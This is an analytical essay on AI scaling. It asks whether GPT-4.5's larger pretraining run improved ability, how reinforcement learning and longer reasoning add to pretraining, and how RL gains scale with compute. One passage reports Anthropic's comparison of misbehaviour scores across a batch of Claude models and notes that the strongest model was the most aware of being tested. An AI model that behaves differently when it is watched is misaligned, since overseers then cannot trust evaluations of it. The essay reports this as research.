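C is the pretraining compute, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in C adds. tmychow estimates that GPT-4 used 2.5e25 FLOP, which puts GPT-4.5 at 2.5e26, and reads GPT-4.5's expected scores off the line. Its actual scores were on or above the line.

The method has two strengths. It extrapolates only to about seven times the training compute of Meta's largest model, which has 405 billion parameters and used roughly 3.6e25 FLOP to train on about 15 trillion tokens. It also compares models of similar age, since OpenAI finished Orion's initial training in the middle of Meta's series of releases. This avoids much of the problem with using the 2023 GPT-4 as a baseline.

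tmychow checked the result by starting from GPT-4's own scores and adding the expected gain. Methods had improved in the two years between the models, by an assumed factor of four a year, so effective compute had grown by 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 times. That is 2.2 tenfold steps, for a predicted gain of 2.2 × b. The two calculations gave very similar predictions. But the larger run supplies only one of those 2.2 steps, and better methods supply the other 1.2. By tmychow's own assumptions, more than half of the gain over GPT-4 would have come without any increase in compute.

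The line is based on eight Llama models that come in only five sizes, because Meta released two versions with 8 billion parameters and three with 70 billion. Five levels of compute are too few to establish whether the trend is straight or has begun to bend.

Saturation also distorts the fit, because a straight line can rise past 100% and test scores can't. If the larger Llama models were already close to the top on some benchmarks, the fitted slope is too shallow and the predicted score for GPT-4.5 is too low. Where the line predicts 90%, a benchmark can hardly distinguish a run that kept up with the trend from one that fell short.

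Post-training is the hardest factor to correct for. A reader of the essay objected that it had become more effective from one generation to the next, and perhaps more focused on popular benchmarks, and that outsiders can't separate its effect without the base models. OpenAI may also have been better at it than Meta. The test is sensitive to post-training because the expected differences in score are small. If GPT-4.5 used only four times GPT-4's compute instead of ten, its predicted score falls by 0.4 × b, or about 4 points by Sevilla's rule of thumb for GPQA. A tenfold run that paid off would therefore score about the same as a fourfold run with good post-training.

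Research on smaller models suggests how to do such a test properly. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They used smaller runs to predict the average error over 17 tasks of a model trained with 20 times as much compute, and were accurate to within one percentage point. The forecasts worked for models trained on the same data, and individual tasks were much harder to predict than the average. A line fitted to Meta's models may therefore not hold for OpenAI's, so OpenAI would need to fit one to its own smaller runs and forecast an average over many tests.

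Their formula may also explain how loss could fall by 3% from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 while GPQA errors fell by more than a third. Under the formula, the same drop in loss removes more errors when the loss is already low, but nobody has shown that this holds for models as large as GPT-4.5.

Even with these weaknesses, the extrapolation makes it hard to defend the view that pretraining stopped raising scores beyond GPT-4's scale. If it had, GPT-4.5 should have scored below the line by most of the gain the line predicts for a tenfold increase in scale. Post-training could have hidden a shortfall that large only if OpenAI's was much better than Meta's. The result is modest evidence for the ability claim, and I would put more weight on it than on the launch-day verdicts.

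tmychow's explanation for the poor reception is that cheaper improvements had arrived first. By mid-2024, models like GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and did as well or better, thanks to better data late in pretraining and better post-training. Lambert reached a similar view after using GPT-4.5. He had expected this round of scaling to produce obvious gains before cost became a serious constraint, and he admits it didn't. In his description, GPT-4 had taken the experience of using these models from okay to good, and GPT-4.5 took it from great to really great. He called the model "ahead of its time", because OpenAI had scaled it beyond what the hardware for running models could support.

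Lambert also predicted that in as little as a year, most of the models people worked with would be of GPT-4.5's scale, and fast. If scale means training compute, this had not happened at Anthropic by late 2026, when the company said that most of its Claude models that year had used less than 1e26 FLOP. Companies kept finding ways to get more out of smaller runs, so calling GPT-4.5 "ahead of its time" made models of that size seem closer to becoming normal than they were.

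### Poor returns or poor execution

Some of the large runs of 2025 may have disappointed because their developers made mistakes or used worse methods than competitors. No developer published results for smaller runs with the same methods, so the evidence on this is indirect.

In a talk quoted in the separate notes page *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's team described some of its difficulties in pretraining GPT-4.5. No single cluster was big enough, so the team had to spread the run over several. Early on, the run was projected to need about two years to finish, and fixing a few problems made it much faster. Delays like these are expensive, but they needn't make the model worse for a given number of FLOP.

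A shortage of data would explain little of any weakness in GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's team said that data had replaced compute as the limit in some respects. Lambert guesses that the model used five times GPT-4's parameters but only twice as much data. If GPT-4 split its compute evenly between the two, the Chinchilla formula implies that this increase would have removed 29% or 33% of GPT-4's reducible loss, depending on the constants. An even split of the same compute would have removed 30% or 34%. However, the formula assumes that the added text is as good as the rest, and low-quality text could have done much more harm.

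xAI's models tell us less. Estimates of Grok 3's compute differ by a factor of ten, so its results can't confirm or refute a prediction about a run of any particular size. The estimates for Grok 4 are somewhat better. xAI pretrained it on more data than any previous model, Transformer reports, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. By the estimates of their compute, Grok 4 took about seven times as much as GPT-5 for a broadly similar result.

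Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to Grok 4's performance. If methods become four times as efficient each year, a sevenfold disadvantage in efficiency is equivalent to being about 17 months behind. That would be poor execution by the standards of the leading companies, but it wouldn't mean that compute had stopped helping. Without the extra compute, Grok 4 might have been well behind GPT-5. Both are reasoning models, so differences in reinforcement learning could also account for part of the result.

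Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, often listed among the large runs that failed, used an estimated two and a half times GPT-4's training compute. That estimate, about 5e25 FLOP, is based on the 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens Meta reported when it previewed the model in April 2025. Meta didn't release the model, but the reason can't be that returns vanish at ten times GPT-4's compute, because the run was far smaller than that.

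A later memo suggests that Meta used Behemoth's training compute badly. According to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, a product manager wrote that a new base model, Avocado, was ten times as compute-efficient as Llama 4 Maverick and a hundred times as efficient as Behemoth. She credited better data, infrastructure and training methods. If the figures are right, Behemoth was a tenth as efficient as Maverick, a smaller model from the same family. Two runs that follow the same scaling law with the same methods should be about equally efficient, so a gap that large suggests a problem with the Behemoth run.

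The memo is not strong evidence because it reached the public second-hand, it promotes a new product, and the report of it doesn't explain how Meta measured efficiency. Meta also said it had used Behemoth to help train Maverick, so Maverick would look efficient partly because its total leaves out the compute used to train Behemoth.

### The models that outsiders never tested

Behemoth and Claude 3.5 Opus have no independent benchmark results because their developers never released them. If companies mostly shelve their failures, the large models that reach the public are an unusually good sample, and fitting a trend to them will overestimate the returns to scale. Unreleased models can also lead people to underestimate those returns. If SemiAnalysis is right that Claude 3.5 Opus helped to train a cheaper model, the public saw only the cheaper one and could easily conclude that size doesn't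 matter. The Decoder repeats a rumour that Anthropic had halted development of Opus, which would make it a shelved failure instead.

GPT-4.5 was nearly a missing case too. OpenAI finished its initial training in September 2024 but did not release it for five months. If OpenAI had never released the model, outsiders would have had only the anonymous reports of November 2024 and no scores to check them against. The delay also made GPT-4.5 compare less well with new models if methods improve fourfold a year, because after five months competing developers could match a given result with little more than half the compute.

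## How reinforcement learning hides what pretraining contributes

A finished model's score depends on the quality of its base model, the RL that followed, and how much reasoning the model generates before answering. o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 at competition mathematics, but it had a large advantage in the last two, so the result can't show how good GPT-4.5's base model was.

### From base model to reasoning model

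A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a mathematics problem, it may write a solution or, as in a textbook, another problem. Developers usually start by training it on example conversations, so that it answers questions in a usable form. For the RL stage, they collect tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming exercises with automatic tests.

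OpenAI and Anthropic keep their RL methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published the one behind its R1 model. In simplified form, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, say 16, each with its own chain of thought. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A checking program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
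3. The training program compares each score with the group's average. If four attempts out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the above-average attempts more probable and those in the others less probable.

The developer repeats this over many thousands of problems, without having to show the model how to reason. The model is more likely to reach the right answer when it checks its work or drops an approach that is failing, so training makes those habits more common. Chains of thought tend to get longer as a result.

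The method can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a hundred tries, the chance is 15%, and at one in ten it is 81%. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A better base model can therefore learn from harder problems, though it has less to gain from easy ones.

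In his post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki likewise calls RL a way to elicit abilities that are latent in the pretrained model. He writes that GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought productively, which motivated the company to train for it and led to modern reasoning models. If he is right, some of the credit for o1 belongs to pretraining, even though o1's base model predicted text no better than GPT-4o's.

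### Loss and ability side by side

Jared Kaplan provides the clearest evidence that RL can raise ability without any change in pretraining. He paired the loss of each of the two companies' models with its score on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 机器之心 reports the figures. The two companies' losses are on different scales, but Anthropic scored all the models on the same index.

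| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
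| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, and o3 scored 22 points higher with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either reasoning model but scored below both.

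Sceptics tend to overlook that GPT-4.5 also scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. That is nearly as large as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took Anthropic eight months. Differences in post-training and training text may explain some of the 10 points, but the gap is a reasonable first estimate of what the larger run added. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one of o3's 22 points.

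The pairs also give a rough estimate of how much pretraining compute would match the gains from RL and longer thinking. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, and each further tenfold increase added another 10 points, then without reasoning OpenAI would have needed about 35 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to reach o1's score and about 160 times to reach o3's. If GPT-4.5 used only three times as much, which is also possible, the factors fall to about 5 and 11. The uncertainty is large, but on either assumption RL and longer thinking together raised OpenAI's scores more than the larger pretraining run did.

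Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal settings and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so comparisons between the companies probably favor Claude. Comparisons among OpenAI's models are more reliable, but o1 and o3 write long chains of thought during the test and GPT-4o does not, so the gap between them reflects both RL and extra inference compute. Similarly, 7.6 of the 10.5 points gained across the three Sonnets came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with an extended thinking mode. The other 2.9 points came with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which had no such mode.

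Equal loss also doesn't prove that two models share a base, because two base models could predict OpenAI's code equally well even if one was trained on far more mathematics.

Kaplan drew up these comparisons to answer Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. As IT之家 explains, a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The numbers support Kaplan on that point, but they don't show that pretraining matters little.

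thezvi goes further and concludes from OpenAI's losses that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, except for GPT-4.5's greater size. This probably gives pretraining too little credit, because OpenAI seems to have used better methods to make GPT-4o smaller and cheaper than GPT-4 at about the same loss. A smaller base model also makes RL cheaper, because the model has to write every attempt in every group.

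### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the ECI grew 90% faster after April 2024, and that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster after October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests that RL was a cause.

The timing matches only loosely, because Epoch elsewhere dates the new RL techniques to around September 2024, five months after its breakpoint for the ECI. An estimate based on a few record-setting models could easily be wrong by a few months, but the first part of the acceleration may be partly due to ordinary models. Epoch AI also warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Most available benchmarks cover programming and mathematics, where RL works best.

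In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun two years earlier, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. He suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both accelerations. Others have credited the second to AI agents that help with research.

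His explanation fits the size of both changes, but Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The theory therefore has to distinguish a first use of RL from a much larger one. Pretraining could also have contributed. 机器之心 lists no losses for Anthropic models between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview in April 2026, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic's base models were already improving when its scores began rising faster.

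### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

Epoch AI has given the most detailed explanation of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods let them triple post-training compute and gain at least as much as they would from tripling pretraining compute.

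Epoch illustrates this with round figures of $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, and tripling post-training another $4 million. If the two steps improve the model equally, a dollar spent on post-training buys 100 times as much improvement. In the same illustration, the new methods let a company reach GPT-4.5's performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the original cost.

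Epoch calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate from limited data, and says the saving varies by benchmark. It also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

This explains why OpenAI spent additional money on RL. It doesn't explain why the company used a smaller base model, since it could have given GPT-4.5 the same RL. Epoch thinks the main reason was time. RL at that scale was new and needed a lot of testing, and each test takes longer and uses more chips on a larger model. OpenAI also had to design and collect good tasks. Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since November 2023. Epoch believes OpenAI did as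 much post-training on a smaller model as its schedule allowed.

Running costs may also have been a factor, but Epoch gives them less weight. A company worried about cost or speed can distil a large model, by training a small one on its output, and serve the small one to customers.

Epoch's account implies that the advantage of RL was temporary. RL took little compute because developers had done so little of it, and by one estimate they were increasing that compute tenfold every four months. If RL started at 1% of pretraining compute, two such increases would make them equal. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, probably with GPT-6.

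### What OpenAI's choice reveals

Sceptics draw a different conclusion from the same decision, arguing that OpenAI would have built a reasoning model on GPT-4.5's base if it had been much better than GPT-4o's. Economists call this an argument from revealed preference, which treats what people do with their own money as better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. It deserves some weight here because OpenAI could see test results that outsiders could not.

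Defenders of scaling reply that a reasoning version would have been too expensive. At GPT-4.5's price, 10,000 reasoning tokens would have cost the customer $1.50 per question, compared with 10 cents at GPT-4o's. If prices roughly follow compute, OpenAI could also have trained GPT-4o on 15 attempts with the compute GPT-4.5 needed for one.

They also point to speed, which depended on the hardware available in early 2025. Suppose GPT-4.5 had 7 trillion total parameters, a plausible guess for a sparse model trained with that much compute, stored at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, so the model would have needed five servers, which would have had to exchange data for every token. Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips and 13.7 terabytes, can each hold the whole model, but they only started coming online in large numbers in mid-2025. GPT-4.5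 was already slow without a chain of thought, and a long one would have made the wait frustrating for most customers.

The replies about price and speed are incomplete because OpenAI could have benefited from a reasoning GPT-4.5 without selling it. It could have kept the model internal and distilled it, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus, sparing customers the high price and slow responses. Only the shortage of time and chips explains why OpenAI might have passed up that option. That explanation is credible because OpenAI was short of chips when it launched GPT-4.5, but nobody outside the company knows what it tried internally.

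Forum user gw (2026) offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform*, calling it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. That period ended around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-4.5 came out during those two years, so the failure can't have been total. But if OpenAI was still fixing its pretraining methods, it had a good reason to try new RL methods on a smaller base model that already worked.

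The best evidence against the sceptics is that OpenAI later built reasoning models on base models as good as GPT-4.5's, and on better ones, once it could afford to. This relies on thezvi's reading of the OpenAI figures, which is that GPT-5.5's base model has about the same loss as GPT-4.5's and GPT-6.2 Astra's has a far lower loss. OpenAI would have had little reason to keep paying for a lower loss if it had learned in 2025 that this was useless for reasoning. Its choice in 2025 is therefore good evidence that a larger base model was the worse investment that year, but weak evidence about how capable a reasoning model built on it would have been.

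### Whether the two stages add or multiply

Forecasters need to know how much a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have gained. AECI provides three of the four scores they need.

| | Without RL for long reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Base with a loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o1: 142.5; o3: 149 |
| Base with a loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | No such model released in 2025 |

If the gains from pretraining and RL simply add up, GPT-4.5 would have scored 152.5 with o1's RL and 159 with o3's. If a better base model gains more from RL, the scores would have been higher. If RL mostly teaches what a larger pretraining run would have taught anyway, they would have been lower, and most of the 10 points GPT-4.5 gained from its size might have disappeared. The difference matters a lot for AGI forecasts, because if the two stages reinforce each other, a developer that scales up both will progress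 faster than the results of either stage suggest.

The answer depends partly on the scale of measurement. Suppose RL multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 2.25. A weak model that solved 10% of the tasks would then solve 20%, and a stronger one that solved 40% would solve 60%, a gain twice as large in percentage points. Indices such as the ECI use an S-shaped curve to convert percentages into ability, and on that scale both models would gain the same amount. A claim that RL "multiplies" the value of pretraining therefore means little without a stated scale.

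In the 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek applied RL directly to its own 671-billion-parameter base model, and the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A similar course of RL on a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached only 47.0%. The larger base model clearly became the better reasoner, but the two companies used different data. The comparison also gives no starting score for the Qwen model, so it can't show which model gained more from RL.

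This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training compute either. If the Qwen base was trained on the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for that generation, it took about 3.5e24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek's sparse base. The difference in results must come from something else, such as DeepSeek's much larger total parameter count or the quality of the data.

The same paper shows how easily a large model's contribution can be overlooked. DeepSeek trained the Qwen model without RL on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The model scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% when trained with RL instead. Someone who saw only the higher score would credit a small model and clever post-training, although the ability came from a larger model.

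A base model's pretraining data can matter as much as its size. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical RL to two models with 3 billion parameters, one from Qwen and one from Meta's Llama family, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the Qwen model scored about 60% and the Llama model about 30%. Before RL, the Qwen model already tended to check its steps and back out of dead ends, which the Llama model seldom did.

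The researchers then tested whether those habits were the cause. They trained the Llama model briefly on examples that contained them, and it caught up with Qwen during RL, even when the solutions in the examples were wrong. Further pretraining on mathematical text selected for the same habits also let Llama catch up. The study covers only one game and very small models, but unlike the comparisons between commercial models, it changes one thing at a time. Its result suggests that how much RL improves a model depends on the base model.

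Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let each model try each problem many times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given enough attempts, sometimes hundreds. This suggests that RL made the models more reliable at finding solutions the base models could already reach, but slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

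If that holds for frontier models, pretraining limits what a model can do, and RL determines how much of that ability a user sees on the first attempt. Larger base models would then become more valuable as RL improves. However, the study used open models that received far less RL than o3 or its successors, and with longer RL training a model may learn to do things that its base model could not do in any practical number of attempts.

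Anthropic has come closest to running the comparison at the frontier. According to 机器之心, it post-trained Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as one batch, with progressively larger and stronger bases. Kaplan used the batch to compare misbehaviour, which fell from 3.19 for Haiku to 2.67 for Fable on Anthropic's scale. He regards this result as preliminary, partly because Fable was the most aware of being tested. He released ability figures for only the top two models. Fable 5.2's loss was 0.006 lower than Opus 5.5's, and it scored 2 points higher on the AECI. Both are reasoning models, so the stronger base kept an advantage after RL in this case, but the two models are too close together to show whether that advantage grew or shrank.

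The evidence leans towards pretraining and RL reinforcing each other, at least in that a weak base model limits what RL can achieve. This evidence comes mostly from small models and from mathematics, and it doesn't give a number that a forecaster could apply to a training run a hundred times larger.

### How to separate them

A developer could settle the question by training a set of models for the purpose. The design below needs no new techniques and would take little extra work for a company that already trains models in several sizes.

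1. **Train the bases.** Pretrain at least three models with the same data mix, tokenizer and methods, using for example 1, 3 and 10 times a fixed amount of compute. Record each one's FLOP and its loss on the same held-out text.
2. **Test them before RL.** Give every base the same short training in answering questions, then score it with one attempt per problem and with several hundred. The second score shows which solutions are within the model's reach.
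3. **Apply the same RL to all of them.** Use the same tasks, the same number of attempts per task and the same number of training steps. None of the models should train on text that a larger one wrote.
4. **Test with reasoning switched off and on.** With it on, give each model the same token budgets, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens per problem.
5. **Compare the gains.** Subtract the small model's gain from RL from the large model's gain. A result near zero means that the stages add, a positive one that they reinforce each other, and a negative one that RL replaces part of what pretraining would have taught.

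The developer should repeat the third step with equal RL compute instead of equal steps, because each attempt takes more compute on a larger model. Equal steps show what the larger base can learn, which bears on the ability claim, but the developer needs the equal-compute comparison to tell whether the larger base was worth the extra compute. The token budgets should also be compared at equal compute. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained with ten times the compute has 3.2 times as many parameters, so the smaller model could write about 32,000 tokens with the compute the larger one uses to write 10,000.

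If the RL tasks resemble the test, scores will rise for models of every size and may reach the maximum, which would make the base models look equally good. The test should therefore include work that a computer can't easily check, such as long analytical writing. RL has less to train on there, so differences between the base models are more likely to show.

Outsiders can do only part of this with commercial models. In some, users can switch off extended thinking, which removes the extra inference compute but not the effects of RL, because the same RL-trained parameters produce the short answers. A model with thinking switched off may therefore still do much better than its base model would after ordinary post-training, so using its score to measure pretraining would overstate what the larger run contributed.

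Open models allow a better approximation, because anyone with enough chips can take base models of several sizes from the same generation, give them identical RL and measure the gains. The largest such models are still much smaller than GPT-4.5, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate from them. For frontier models, the easiest improvement would be for Anthropic to publish the loss, training compute and AECI of all four models in its 5.5 batch, with thinking on and off.

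## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can keep improving models

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning raised OpenAI's scores more than GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run did. If the returns to pretraining have fallen, forecasts of early AGI depend on gains like these continuing. Forecasters therefore need to know how much each tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores, and how many more such increases companies can afford.

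### What OpenAI's charts imply

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition. One showed the score rising with the compute spent on RL, and the other with the compute spent on each answer, called inference compute. Both plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

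A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. Using ten times the RL compute raises the score about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

Later charts are broadly consistent with this. In one from o3's launch, o1's and o3's scores rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. o3 also matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as Ord's rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 in turn needs about a third of o3's tokens on two tests of software and science, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 received.

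To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates, one of them from programs that play board games. They suggest that increasing training compute 100 times improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000 times. RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same gain, so it would take about a million times the RL compute to match one full step in OpenAI's old GPT numbering. Ord thinks this fits how little information RL provides. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token of text, whereas in RL a chain of thought thousands of tokens long may be marked only right or wrong. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

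The AECI scores in the previous section allow a rough check that Ord did not make. o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 after about ten times the RL, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o after somewhere between three and ten times the pretraining compute. If the pretraining increase was tenfold, a hundredfold increase would be worth 20 points, which RL could match with about 1,000 times the compute. If it was threefold, RL would need about 3 million times the compute. Ord's estimate of a million times is within that range, towards the pessimistic end. But if o3 also used more inference compute than o1 during the tests, some of its 6.5-point gain came from inference, and this check overstates the gains from RL.

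### Paying for the gain at every use

Ord also argues that companies have to pay for much of the benefit of RL again whenever someone uses the model. He plots the scores of Claude 3.6 Sonnet and its reasoning successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against the number of tokens they wrote. At equal length, the successor was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which RL had taught it to use productively. Ord estimates that RL added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, while 30 times the tokens makes each answer 30 times as expensive. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay for each answer separately.

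In reply, Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by Redwood Research, separates models that use more tokens because they take on longer tasks from models whose cost is rising relative to a person's. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $5. If the next model completes a ten-hour task for $50, it still costs 5% as much as the engineer, and developers could repeat the step many times. If it needs $500 for that task, its cost has risen to 50% of the engineer's, and another tenfold rise in that share would make it five times as expensive as the engineer.

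Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was the cheaper kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs use invented data, as he says, so they illustrate the question but aren't evidence for an answer. A reader of his post proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If the cost does double faster, Ord's concern is justified.

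Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and that extra inference is often more efficient than extra RL for solving tasks already within a model's reach, but it disputes that the cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, thanks to smaller models, more concise reasoning, better inference software and cheaper chips. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

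Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained on the output of large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has been possible only with more expensive models. For an AGI forecast, falling prices suggest that an ability too expensive to use at first would become affordable within a few years, which shortens the delay between the first demonstration and wide use, but they aren't evidence that the next ability will arrive when forecast.

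### What controlled experiments show

Company charts seldom reveal what else changed between one point and the next. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments that do. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held out of training. The researchers described each run with an S-shaped curve:

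R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises, so a higher B means a more efficient run.

Suppose a model starts at 25%, its ceiling is 65% and B is 2, about the value in one fit to the study's recommended recipe. The model scores 45% at the midpoint, 61% with three times the midpoint's compute, and nearly 65% with ten times. Another tenfold increase would add less than half a point. Pretraining loss approaches its floor far more gradually.

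In the largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and continued to 100,000 hours. The results stayed close to the forecast. A power law fitted to the same early data wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate through 45,000. In both cases, the early part of a run predicted the rest of the same run at two to three times the compute. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a small model can predict a large one, and the increases were far smaller than the ten-thousandfold increases in Ord's argument. Even at full rated speed, 100,000 hours on the team's chips would come to less than 1e24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

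The ceiling depends on how the developer trains the model. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one and beat its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) concludes from this and related work that training data, the quality of the checking program and the model's design can change the ceiling, while optimisation details mostly affect speed.

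On a curve with B = 2, a model makes most of its gain within a single tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's AIME scores rose across four tenfold increases. Either OpenAI's curves were much shallower or, more likely, the company raised the ceiling along the way, for example by adding tasks. In that case, Ord's slope reflects the company's research improvements as well as the added compute.

Epoch AI uses the same study to question the figure of 10,000. In its reading, the recommended recipe has more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold steps, so Ord's 10,000 would become 100 and his million would become 1,000. Epoch also objected that the o1 charts lacked numbers on the horizontal axis. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a revised version of his essay from November 2025, Ord had by then found a labelled copy confirming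 that both axes covered a factor of 100. His reading of the charts therefore looks sound, but it describes the methods of 2024 and early 2025, and the multiples he derives from it could be far too high for better methods.

### Newer studies and the limits of a straight line

Companies have since reported steadier RL. Meta says that the success rate of its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, on its training tasks rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to keep up this kind of improvement over many thousands of steps. These reports show that long RL runs can now stay stable. But log-linear improvement is also the pattern Ord describes, in which each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor, and Meta's curve covers tasks the model was training on.

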